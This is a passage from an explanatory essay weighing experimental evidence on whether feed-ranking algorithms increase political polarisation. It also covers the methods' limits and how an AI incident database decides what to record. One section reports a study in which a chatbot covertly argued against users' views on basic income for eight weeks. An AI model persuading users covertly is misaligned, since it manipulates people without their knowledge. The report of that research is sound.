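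Researchers then disagreed about what the chronological feed had been compared with. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. The control group was therefore using an unusually cautious version of the algorithm for part of the experiment. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day.

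Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could matter. If the chronological share is set to 100, the ranked share is about 59. Undoing a 24% cut would raise it to 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, which is only 22% below the chronological feed. This probably overcorrects, because the cut covered only about the last 50 of the experiment's 90 days, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

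The critique could remove a large part of the reported difference in exposure, but on these figures it would not reverse the difference. It does not measure hostility or opinions. The critics reasonably worry that the ordinary algorithm might have affected attitudes in ways the emergency version did not. Nobody outside Meta can check this properly, because the company has not published the timing and effects of most of the changes. Courthouse News reported that the study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said Facebook had publicly acknowledged changing its algorithm but the researchers had not discussed the subject widely.

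### An imitation of YouTube

Liu and colleagues built a website that looked and worked like YouTube, so they did not have to rely on a platform. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four experiments and measured their opinions on either gun control or the minimum wage.

In three of the experiments, people watched a first video and then chose each later video from four real YouTube recommendations. For some participants, three of the four had the same political slant as the video just watched, while for others the four were evenly split. Participants watched up to five videos, which took 23 minutes on average, and answered questions roughly a week before watching and again immediately afterwards.

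The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with people of the same politics who got balanced recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But most effects on opinions and on affective polarisation were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

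These experiments could reliably detect opinion shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The choice of first video shifted moderates' opinions by two or three times that much. The videos could evidently persuade people within the session, which makes the small effect of the recommendations more informative.

The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole by showing some people increasingly extreme videos, and also found no detectable polarising effect. Such sequences may also be uncommon in practice. In the recommendations that Liu and colleagues collected from YouTube, the videos recommended after an extreme video were on average slightly more moderate.

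Twenty-three minutes is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of watching YouTube. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure, on a small vulnerable group, or from earlier versions of YouTube's algorithm. Their evidence counts mainly against the claim that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of ordinary viewers.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

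If hostile posts are what polarises people, an experiment that changes only those posts should be more likely to find an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran such an experiment on X (formerly Twitter), described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) and later published in *Science*. Their browser extension rearranged each participant's feed as it loaded, without X's help.

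A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The extension treated a post as polarising if it had at least four of them. After three days with no changes to the feed, one experiment pushed polarising posts far down it for seven days, and a parallel experiment added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished.

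| Experiment | Participants | Change in exposure to polarising posts | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer polarising posts | 727 | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More polarising posts | 529 | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The two results support each other because they are similar in size and opposite in direction, but both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. Participants also reported changes in anger and sadness when asked inside the feed, but these changes had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Nearly three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

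This is good evidence that the contents of a feed can change how people feel about the other party. It is less direct evidence that engagement ranking has this effect, because the researchers chose which posts to move. In their data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but polarising political posts did not get more than moderate ones. A ranking that favours engagement might therefore show people more politics without specifically favouring the most hostile kind. However, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile posts, so the two studies do not fully agree on this point.

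### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, so some people had to switch it off, some had to switch it on, and the rest kept the feed they had.

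| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD, not significant |
| Conservative views on policies and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 SD, not significant | +0.002 SD, not significant |

SD stands for standard deviation. In concrete terms, people who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

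The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off is too large to dismiss easily, although a significant result next to a non-significant one does not by itself prove that two effects differ. If switching it off reversed the effect of switching it on, views should have moved by about 0.12 standard deviations in the liberal direction. The published p-value for switching off implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal of that size.

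The likely explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It promoted posts by political activists, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Anyone who later returns to the chronological feed still sees posts from the accounts they began to follow. This may also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where the researchers only switched the algorithm off, after it had had years to influence people's choices.

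The explanation is not certain. Users who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may have been more easily influenced by the algorithmic one for reasons the researchers could not observe. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other characteristics and found the same asymmetry. Unobserved differences, such as personality, could still contribute to it.

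A shift towards conservative views is also not polarisation in itself. Republicans and independents seemed to account for the change, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the gap between the parties would have grown, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Six months of calmer feeds

Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments, from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, and the sample contained 9,386 people. Some kept the platforms' own ranking. The others got one of five alternatives, several of which came from a competition among researchers:

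- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- One replaced political posts with posts that went against stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with posts that a language model expected people in both parties to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

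Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap on the feeling thermometer narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, because people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The largest reductions were 0.044 standard deviations for adding news and 0.042 for promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones.

A shift this small is hard to detect. A simple comparison would need about 21,500 people in each group, according to the formula for the invented ranking change. Surveying the same people before and after, as Stray and colleagues did, reduces that number, but their final survey had only 3,739 responses. They had also named ten main outcomes in advance. If these were independent and each tested at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The estimates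 for all five alternatives pointed towards less polarisation, which is reassuring, but the result needs repeating.

If the estimated reduction of 0.027 is right, it could still matter in a large population. On the invented bell curve, it would leave about 140,000 fewer people per 100 million with a harmful level of hostility. However, the calmer feeds did not measurably reduce support for partisan violence or increase empathy for the other party. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

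Commercial pressure might not always prevent such a change. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform and year | Length of treatment | What changed | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Chronological order instead of ranking | No significant change |
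| Liu and colleagues | YouTube-like site, 2021–2024 | About 23 minutes | More one-sided or more extreme videos | Little or no detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | X's algorithm on or off | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | 7 days | Fewer or more polarising posts | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–2025 | Up to 6 months | Five calmer rankings | Gap 1.5 degrees narrower |

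The treatments explain much of the difference in results. Facebook's chronological feed changed several kinds of content at once. It reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and their effects could have cancelled each other out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to cause hostility.

Platforms differ in how much political content their users see. During the baseline period of the reranking experiment, an average of 32% of the posts participants saw on X were about politics or social issues. The experiment had excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of those screened. Reranking political posts would do little for people who see few of them, such as someone who uses Instagram for recipes.

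These results also may not hold in an ordinary month or in another country. Most of the experiments took place around American presidential elections, when politics fills more of the feed but many people have already made up their minds. Facebook had emergency measures in place in late 2020, and X had a new owner in 2023.

People may revise their opinion of a current event after a few weeks of new information, whereas their feelings about the other party have usually formed over many years. This could be why X's algorithm changed people's views on Ukraine and the Trump investigations but had no detectable effect on affective polarisation.

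Some of the apparent conflict is only statistical, since one experiment can find no significant change and another a small change when the underlying effect is the same. The published figures for switching on X's algorithm imply a confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations for the combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. An effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found would fit inside that interval.

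The experiments that changed affective polarisation used feeds that researchers had designed. Comparisons between a major platform's real algorithm and a chronological feed have not shown that the algorithm increases affective polarisation. The evidence that feeds can make people slightly more or less hostile is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that commercial ranking has made them more hostile is much weaker.

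### Whether small nudges add up

People who blame ranking for a large rise in polarisation usually argue that its small effects accumulate. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of the 2020 changes to Facebook's ranking at less than 0.03 standard deviations after a month and a half, while affective polarisation grew by 1.1 standard deviations nationwide. If ranking added 0.03 every month and a half and none of it faded, the total would reach 1.1 in under five years. If the effect stays at 0.03 however long people use the feed, ranking would account for less than 3% of the growth. The experiments were too small and too short to tell which is right.

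*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is a rare test of repeated nudges, although it used a chatbot rather than a feed. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people who had already used their chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

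The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. That is a change of about 1 percentage point in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), which was not distinguishable from zero. The one open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The effect also did not clearly grow. Weekly surveys showed no upward trend. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded.

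Another part of the study suggests why. In a separate test before the eight weeks, a chatbot that spoke favourably of social media moved users' opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101. At a steady rate, the effect faded by about 16% a week. Suppose a feed moves opinions by a further 0.01 standard deviations each week (an invented figure). Without fading, the total would reach 1.04 after two years. If 16% of the accumulated effect fades each week, the total levels off at about 0.064, where the weekly loss equals the weekly gain. The estimate of fading is imprecise and comes from a single topic, but even slow fading keeps the total effect of small nudges low.

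There are good reasons not to apply the chatbot result directly to feeds. Exposure was very low: four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, and the average was about three conversations when the chatbot argued for basic income and about two when it argued against it. By comparison, people in the reranking experiment on X had been seeing roughly 17 polarising posts a day before it began. The chatbot also argued against what its users believed, while a feed can give people more of what they already agree with. And Velez and colleagues measured opinion about a policy, which may behave differently from dislike of a party.

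A feed can also renew its own effect. Someone who starts following an activist because of a recommendation will keep seeing that activist's posts, so the exposure continues even if the influence of each post fades. The asymmetry on X is consistent with this. But six months of calmer feeds changed thermometer ratings by 1.5 degrees, while one week without polarising posts changed them by about 2. The treatments differed too much for the comparison to prove much, but it gives no sign of an effect that builds up over months.

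### A rise that began before ranked feeds

Sceptics also have an argument from timing, which does not depend on these experiments. According to Stray and colleagues, affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, or about 24 degrees. Facebook did not exist until 2004, and Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016. If the rise was steady, about half of it happened before Facebook. Something else must have caused that part and may have continued to increase polarisation afterwards.

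People in most democracies use the same few platforms, so if ranking were a powerful cause everywhere, polarisation should have risen widely after those platforms arrived. It has risen in some countries, but the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that over four decades it rose unusually fast in the United States and fell in several other wealthy democracies.

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the belief that social media is a primary cause of polarisation as a common misperception. Experiments in which people stop using a platform altogether have had mixed results. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation, but *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports essentially no effect in France on polarisation in feelings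 about parties, ideological groups, or people with and without an immigrant background.

Ranked feeds could contribute to polarisation even if it was rising before they existed, just as smoking causes lung disease even though people had lung disease before cigarettes. Feeds could have sustained a rise that would otherwise have slowed, and a graph would still show a steady increase. They could also do more damage in some political systems than in others. A feed that promotes attacks on the other party may matter more in a country with two hostile parties than in one where several parties have to form coalitions.

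If this reply is right, ranking may still contribute to polarisation, but it is less likely to be the main cause. If the same software polarises one country and not another, the difference between the countries also needs explaining. Polarisation would then be what Kahn calls a compound case, with several causes.

The 1.5 degrees that calmer feeds removed in the experiments is about 6% of the 24-degree rise. That figure is not an estimate of how much of the rise ranking caused, because some of the feeds added conciliatory posts or news that a neutral feed would not contain. It could also understate what a platform could achieve, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and everyone else, including the politicians and journalists whose posts participants read, still used the ordinary feed.

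## What experiments on individual users cannot measure

Most experiments on polarisation measure what happens to one person when that person's feed changes and everyone else's stays the same. The effect on a country of changing everybody's feed may be very different.

### The assumption behind a randomised trial

In a standard randomised trial, researchers use the control group to estimate what would have happened to the treated people without the treatment. This works only if one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call such effects interference, and the assumption that there are none is part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption" (SUTVA).

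The assumption that treating one person does not affect others is reasonable for a headache pill but less reasonable for a vaccine. Vaccinated people infect fewer of those around them, so the control group becomes healthier too, and the vaccine looks less useful than it is.

Feeds resemble the vaccine in that one user's feed affects other people. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that someone whom researchers switch to a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the ranked feed and passed on. One user's clicks also change the prediction model's forecasts for strangers with similar habits. In a survey of 100 people by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

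Creators also connect the two groups, because their audiences usually include people from both. *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* (2019) warns that a ranking chosen for its effect on viewers may reduce exposure for less popular creators, and that such indirect effects are hard to measure with ordinary experiments.

### A trial that finds one point when the effect is five

In a made-up example, a new ranking raises the hostility of each user who gets it by 1 point on a 100-point scale. Creators notice that harsh posts now reach more people, so they write more of them. Once creators have fully adapted, everyone who reads their posts is another 4 points more hostile, whichever ranking they have.

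If a share *p* of users gets the new ranking and creators adapt in proportion, hostility rises by 1 + 4*p* among treated users and by 4*p* among control users.

| Share of users with the new ranking | Rise among treated users | Rise among control users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 100% | 5.00 | No control users left | Unknown |

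A trial on 1% of users finds that a new ranking raises hostility by 1 point. The company then gives the ranking to everyone, and hostility rises by 5 points. A bigger trial would not have measured the full rise, because the difference between the groups is still 1 point when half the users have the new ranking. In that trial, hostility also rises by 2 points in the control group, which hints at the wider effect, but researchers would have to compare the group with an earlier period, when the news was different too.

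The example assumes that the harsher posts reach both groups equally. If the new ranking showed treated users more of them, the trial would measure some of the extra 4 points.

A feature's indirect effects can be larger than its direct ones. In the Facebook voting experiment that Kommerskollegium cites, users could share that they had voted and see how many others had. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, this produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through its effect on users' friends, for a total nearly six times the direct effect. A second experiment in 2012 replicated the findings. These experiments measured turnout, though, and nobody has shown that hostility spreads between friends at a similar rate.

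### How a trial can overstate an effect

Interference can also make an effect look too large, especially when people compete for something limited. Suppose 100 creators get 1,000 views a day each, and a platform tests a boost on one of them. That creator gains 500 views a day from the other 99, who lose about 5 each. Comparing 1,500 views with 995 gives an apparent gain of about 51%. If the platform then boosts all 100 creators equally and viewers spend no more time watching, each creator still gets 1,000 views a day.

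The same could happen with hostility. Suppose another ranking directly raises hostility by 3 points, but once everyone has it, so many users mute the harshest accounts that creators soften their tone, which lowers hostility by 2 points for everyone. A small trial would show a 3-point increase even though full deployment would raise hostility by only 1 point.

Community notes are fact-checks that volunteers write and a platform attaches to posts. They had a large effect in experiments, but a model fitted to data from the 2020 American election predicted that they would barely change what the population saw. Influential accounts spread posts widely before a note appears, and many posts never get one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that later observations confirmed that the notes came too late to significantly reduce engagement with misinformation.

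They still expect underestimates to be more common in social media research. This is plausible, but they base it on reasoning about how platforms work, not on a count of trials that turned out to be wrong.

### Slow effects and shared surroundings

Even without interference, an experiment can end too soon. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of long-term smokers who stop for two weeks. They become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make cigarettes look good for people.

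Many experiments also take away something people have used for years. Someone who stops using the language app Duolingo for a week will lose hardly any fluency, but that does not mean the app taught them nothing. Researchers use the term hysteresis when removing a cause does not reverse its effect. The experiment on X fits this pattern because switching the algorithm on shifted opinions, but switching it off did not shift them back.

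An ideal comparison group would never have encountered social media, but close to 5 billion people now use it. In most countries, the remaining non-users are too unusual to represent everyone else, and they still live among users and hear the same politicians. A typical trial can therefore measure only the effect of slightly more or less exposure, as in Rose's example of universal smoking.

Feedback on social media may have made politicians less civil. Frimer and others, cited by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, found a 23% increase in incivility among American politicians and attributed it partly to the positive feedback their uncivil tweets received. An experiment on individual users would miss any effect of this change, because the treatment and control groups hear the same politicians. The role of feedback is less certain than the increase itself, because American politics was also becoming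 more hostile for other reasons.

Despite these gaps, trials on individual users can still answer some questions. For example, a trial can measure what happens to one person who gives up Instagram for a month while everyone else stays, which is what someone considering a break wants to know.

### Randomising whole clusters

If researchers give the same treatment to people who influence one another, less of the effect reaches the control group. They can randomise towns, online communities, or clusters in a social network that have many connections inside them and few between them.

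Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, explain how they do this at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with hundreds of millions of users. They first map who interacts with whom, weighting each connection by follows, comments, likes, shares and messages. An algorithm then looks for tightly connected clusters of users. Without a size limit, a cluster can be so large that a single random assignment decides the treatment of a large part of the platform. Min and colleagues therefore penalise clusters that grow past half of a maximum size, and split any that exceed the maximum by moving out the members with the weakest ties. They recommend a maximum of 0.1% to 1% of all users.

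Min and colleagues assign whole clusters of users at random and use people's earlier behaviour to reduce noise in the results. In a test of a sharing strategy, this substantially reduced spillover compared with assigning users one by one, and they consider the resulting estimates more accurate. The test shows that the method is practical on a huge network, but it did not measure hostility.

Some leakage always remains. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), about LinkedIn's experiments, reports a loss rate of about 20% when an earlier version of its method formed clusters. To see what leakage does, suppose that in the hostility example creators get 80% of their audience from their own cluster, and users get 80% of their posts from it. The cluster trial would then find

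1 + (4 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 3.56 points

That is much closer to 5 than the individual trial came, but still too low.

Assigning people by cluster also makes estimates less precise, because people in the same cluster tend to be alike. When researchers assign people individually, they need about 6,300 per group to detect a shift in hostility of 0.05 standard deviations. With clusters of 1,000 people, and only 1% of the variation in hostility lying between clusters, they need 1 + (999 × 0.01), or about 11, times as many people, which is about 69,000 per group.

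A large platform could easily run experiments that randomise clusters of connected users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that companies have long used such designs to test their own products, whereas the academic collaborations with Meta on societal effects randomised individuals. But a president or a national newspaper reaches people in every cluster, so even these designs cannot measure how they adapt to a recommender system. Researchers would have to compare whole countries, and there are few countries to compare.

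### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

When a product reaches different places at different times, researchers can compare places that have it with places that don't have it yet. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) did this for Facebook in *Social Media and Mental Health*. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and opened to the general public in September 2006. Students needed an email address from a participating college to join. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile, so Facebook reached nearly the whole community at once.

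The researchers combined the dates of Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a health survey from 2000 to 2008. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change at colleges that had just received Facebook and subtracts the change at colleges where access stayed the same. If depression rises from 25% to 29% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 20% to 22% at one that doesn't have it yet, the estimated effect is 4 − 2, or 2 percentage points.

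Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect was largest among students already at risk because of characteristics such as age and sex, and it seemed to grow over several semesters. Because whole colleges got Facebook, the estimate includes the effect of friends' use as well as a student's own. Experiments that pay individual users to log off leave out the effect of friends' use.

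The method works only if depression rates at the colleges would have followed parallel trends without Facebook. In the invented case, if depression was rising everywhere by 10% of its starting rate rather than by 2 points, the first college would have reached 27.5% without Facebook, and the true effect would be 1.5 points.

Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts that the trends were parallel. Elite universities got Facebook first and community colleges were among the last, and the first group's mental health was already worse by about as much as the estimated effect. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 (standard error 0.040), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.14 that includes both zero and the original estimate. Braghieri and colleagues reply that leaving out the first group could bias the estimate downwards, since those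 students were more vulnerable and had Facebook for longer. Eckles answers that greater vulnerability is a further reason to doubt parallel trends, but still considers the design more promising than most, partly because it captures spillovers.

The study is reasonable evidence that a social network can affect a whole community's mental health, but Facebook had no content feed at the time, so it is not evidence about recommender systems. The same method could test a ranking change that a company introduced country by country, as long as the company did not base the order on how tense each country's politics already were.

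### The block on news in Canada

Sometimes a platform changes for everyone in a country on a single day. In June 2023, Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to pay news organisations, and Meta responded on 9 August by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users.

In *When journalism is turned off*, Parker, Park and colleagues (2024) compared Facebook activity before and after the block, from June to December 2023. They collected posts from 987 pages of news outlets, 183 pages of politicians, commentators and other political voices, and 589 political and local community groups. National outlets lost about 64% of their engagement and local outlets about 85%. Activity in the groups did not change. Members could no longer post links to news, so they posted screenshots of articles, which drew about as much engagement in total as the links had.

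Almost half of the local outlets stopped posting on Facebook within four months. An experiment on individual users would have missed this, because hiding news from 1% of users would shrink each outlet's Facebook audience by about 1%, too small a loss to make an editor abandon a page.

The effect on misinformation is less clear. In political groups, links to known misinformation sites fell from 2.8% of all links to 1.4%, or from about 81 a day to 37. But The Star's *Analysis-When Facebook blocks news, studies show the political risks that follow* (2024) cites figures from the ratings company NewsGuard showing that "unreliable" sources rose from 2.2% of engagement to 6.9%. Both could be right, because if NewsGuard's figure is a share of engagement with all news sources, a 70% loss among reliable outlets would produce that rise even if unreliable ones gained nothing.

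A year after Meta blocked news in Canada, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) estimated that engagement had fallen by 43% across five social media platforms, and found that only 22% of Canadians knew about the block. But engagement is not the same as reading. *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago*, a blog post, cites estimates that visits to the Toronto Star's website fell by 27.8% over the same year, while visits to the National Post's rose by 20.4%.

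Researchers can use a shock like this to see how publishers and users respond together, but they have no control group. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of other changes, such as the broader decline in news visibility described in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). Researchers could partly correct for this by tracking similar outlets in a country without a block. They would still be measuring the effects of removing news, and would learn little about how ranking affects hostility.

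### Simulated users

In a simulation, researchers can change everyone's feed and compare the result with a run without the change. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a social network of 500 users played by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a profile based on a respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, the software picked one user, who could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from other accounts.

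Over five runs, about 92% of follow links connected users with the same political affiliation. The top 10% of users had at least three quarters of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with an average correlation of 0.11, although in one run it was 0.01. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes in deliberately extreme forms.

| Change | Main result |
|---|---|
| Show unfollowed accounts' posts newest first | Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, but partisan users gained influence |
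| Favour posts with few reposts | Top user had 132 followers on average, down from 203 |
| Show more posts from the other party | Little change |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | Same-party links fell to about 87% and partisan users lost influence, but attention became slightly more unequal |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Users followed and reposted more, with little change in the network |
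| Hide biographies | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, from the way reposting shapes whom people follow. Their results support this conclusion better for political separation, which persisted when feeds were chronological, than for inequality, which fell sharply. Each user's original feed already included a simple recommender, which filled half of the feed with popular posts from strangers.

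The simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it produces the pattern among real people. A language model asked to play a Republican or a Democrat may act out a stereotype. Two other models gave similar results for the original network, so a quirk of one model is a less likely explanation, but the models could still share a bias. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that such simulations are very hard to validate. They measured who followed and reposted whom, but not how users felt about the other party. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses simulated users for a more modest purpose, to compare several possible changes to a feed before researchers test any on people.

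### Can the claim of a hidden effect be wrong?

A sceptic may object that no trial result could count against the argument. If a trial finds that ranking increases hostility, that is evidence of harm, and if it finds no effect, the harm must lie in something the trial could not measure.

When users affect one another, a null result from an experiment on individual users leaves the effect on the population open. But it is not evidence of harm, because the same spillovers could hide a benefit.

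The claim itself can still fail if its supporters say beforehand what they expect and how large it should be. Someone who believes the invented story, with its 1 direct point and 4 indirect ones, is committed to several predictions:

- If a platform varies the share of people with the new ranking across nearly closed communities, control users should become about 3.6 points more hostile where 90% of people have it, and 0.4 points where 10% do. If the rise is the same in both, creators are not having the supposed effect.
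- Creators whose audiences mostly have the new ranking should start to write more harshly than similar creators whose audiences do not.
- If the ranking reaches regions in a random order, hostility should rise in each region after it arrives and not before.
- New users who get a chronological feed from their first day should end up less hostile than new users who get the ranked one. If the two groups still match after several years, neither short experiments nor lasting effects of past use can explain the earlier null results.

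*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers without a platform's cooperation use open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can alter the recommender, the app or the moderation tools. Researchers would still have to recruit whole communities to deal with interference, because scattered volunteers would keep reading posts written for everyone else's feed.

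Affective polarisation has fallen in several wealthy democracies, which counts against the strongest claim, that ranked feeds add several points of hostility wherever they are introduced. But those figures cover four decades, mostly before ranked feeds existed, so comparing polarisation in the years just before and after the feeds arrived would be a stricter test. Anyone who expects ranking to polarise only some countries should name them before seeing the results.

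## What an incident database requires before it records a harm

Even if researchers randomised whole regions and found that a new ranking made people more hostile wherever it was introduced, an incident database might not record the result, because each database has its own definition of an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. The differences matter a great deal for a slow harm spread across millions of people, but hardly at all for a fatal crash, which meets almost any definition.

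### Five questions for an editor

Atherton and McGregor published the second version of their guide for the AI Incident Database on 1 October 2026. It defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether a case qualifies, editors work through five questions:

1. Is there a specific event? A single occurrence or a traceable series will do, but a general risk, trend or criticism will not.
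2. Is there an identifiable AI system? The exact model can be unknown.
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm? The editor must be able to name an affected party, property interest, institution or social system, and a consequence worse than ordinary inconvenience.
5. Is there enough evidence? The editor needs a source that backs up the basic facts.

A near harm is an event that could easily have caused harm if something outside the system had not intervened. A robot behaving dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but a robot that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually does not.

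To decide whether a system caused a harm, Atherton and McGregor recommend a but-for test, which means asking whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system. The system does not have to be the only cause or the main one. They list a harmful ranking or recommendation among the ways a system can be implicated, so the rules do not exclude recommenders as such.

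The guide also lists material that editors should presume to be outside the incident collection, including forecasts, general criticism of a technology, test failures without consequences, and routine outages. The list also includes "aggregate claims that cannot be resolved into identifiable events", unless the claims describe a bounded episode. Studies that report a pattern without identifying particular cases belong in a second tier, as "issues". So do sources that show only a statistical disparity, until someone can identify the incidents behind it.

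The imaginary regional experiment would be a borderline case. It shows a pattern, and nobody could identify the people the ranking harmed. But the company introduced the ranking on known dates in known places, so an editor could reasonably treat this as a bounded episode. The argument for recording an incident would be much weaker if a company made 20 small changes over several years, even though in the earlier arithmetic those changes together pushed about 48 times as many people over the line as one change did.

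### From incidents to issues

The database's editors described a more open policy in 2024. Paeth and colleagues wrote that when an AI system seems to have harmed society without any tangible harm to individuals, the database "opts to take this broader perspective and index such incidents". Atherton and McGregor, two of that paper's five authors, also wrote the 2026 guide, under which a study of such a harm is an issue by default.

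This is a narrower rule, but the change may be smaller than it looks. Atherton and McGregor call their rules defaults, and editors can depart from them when applying them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence. A social system can still be the harmed party. The guide's list of what is new in the second version includes campaigns and vocabulary but not aggregate harm, so editors may already have been working this way. The 2024 paper described how the database handled hard cases, whereas the guide is a set of instructions for editors handling ordinary submissions.

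McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the second tier, issues, in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* to deal with a backlog of reports that did not meet the criteria for incidents. Rejecting these reports would have lost useful warnings. At least nine of them concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. No misidentification was known at the time. An editor could have argued that the system's mere existence violated people's rights, but the guards might have imposed the same harms without it, so the case might have failed the but-for test. The database could still keep the case as an issue.

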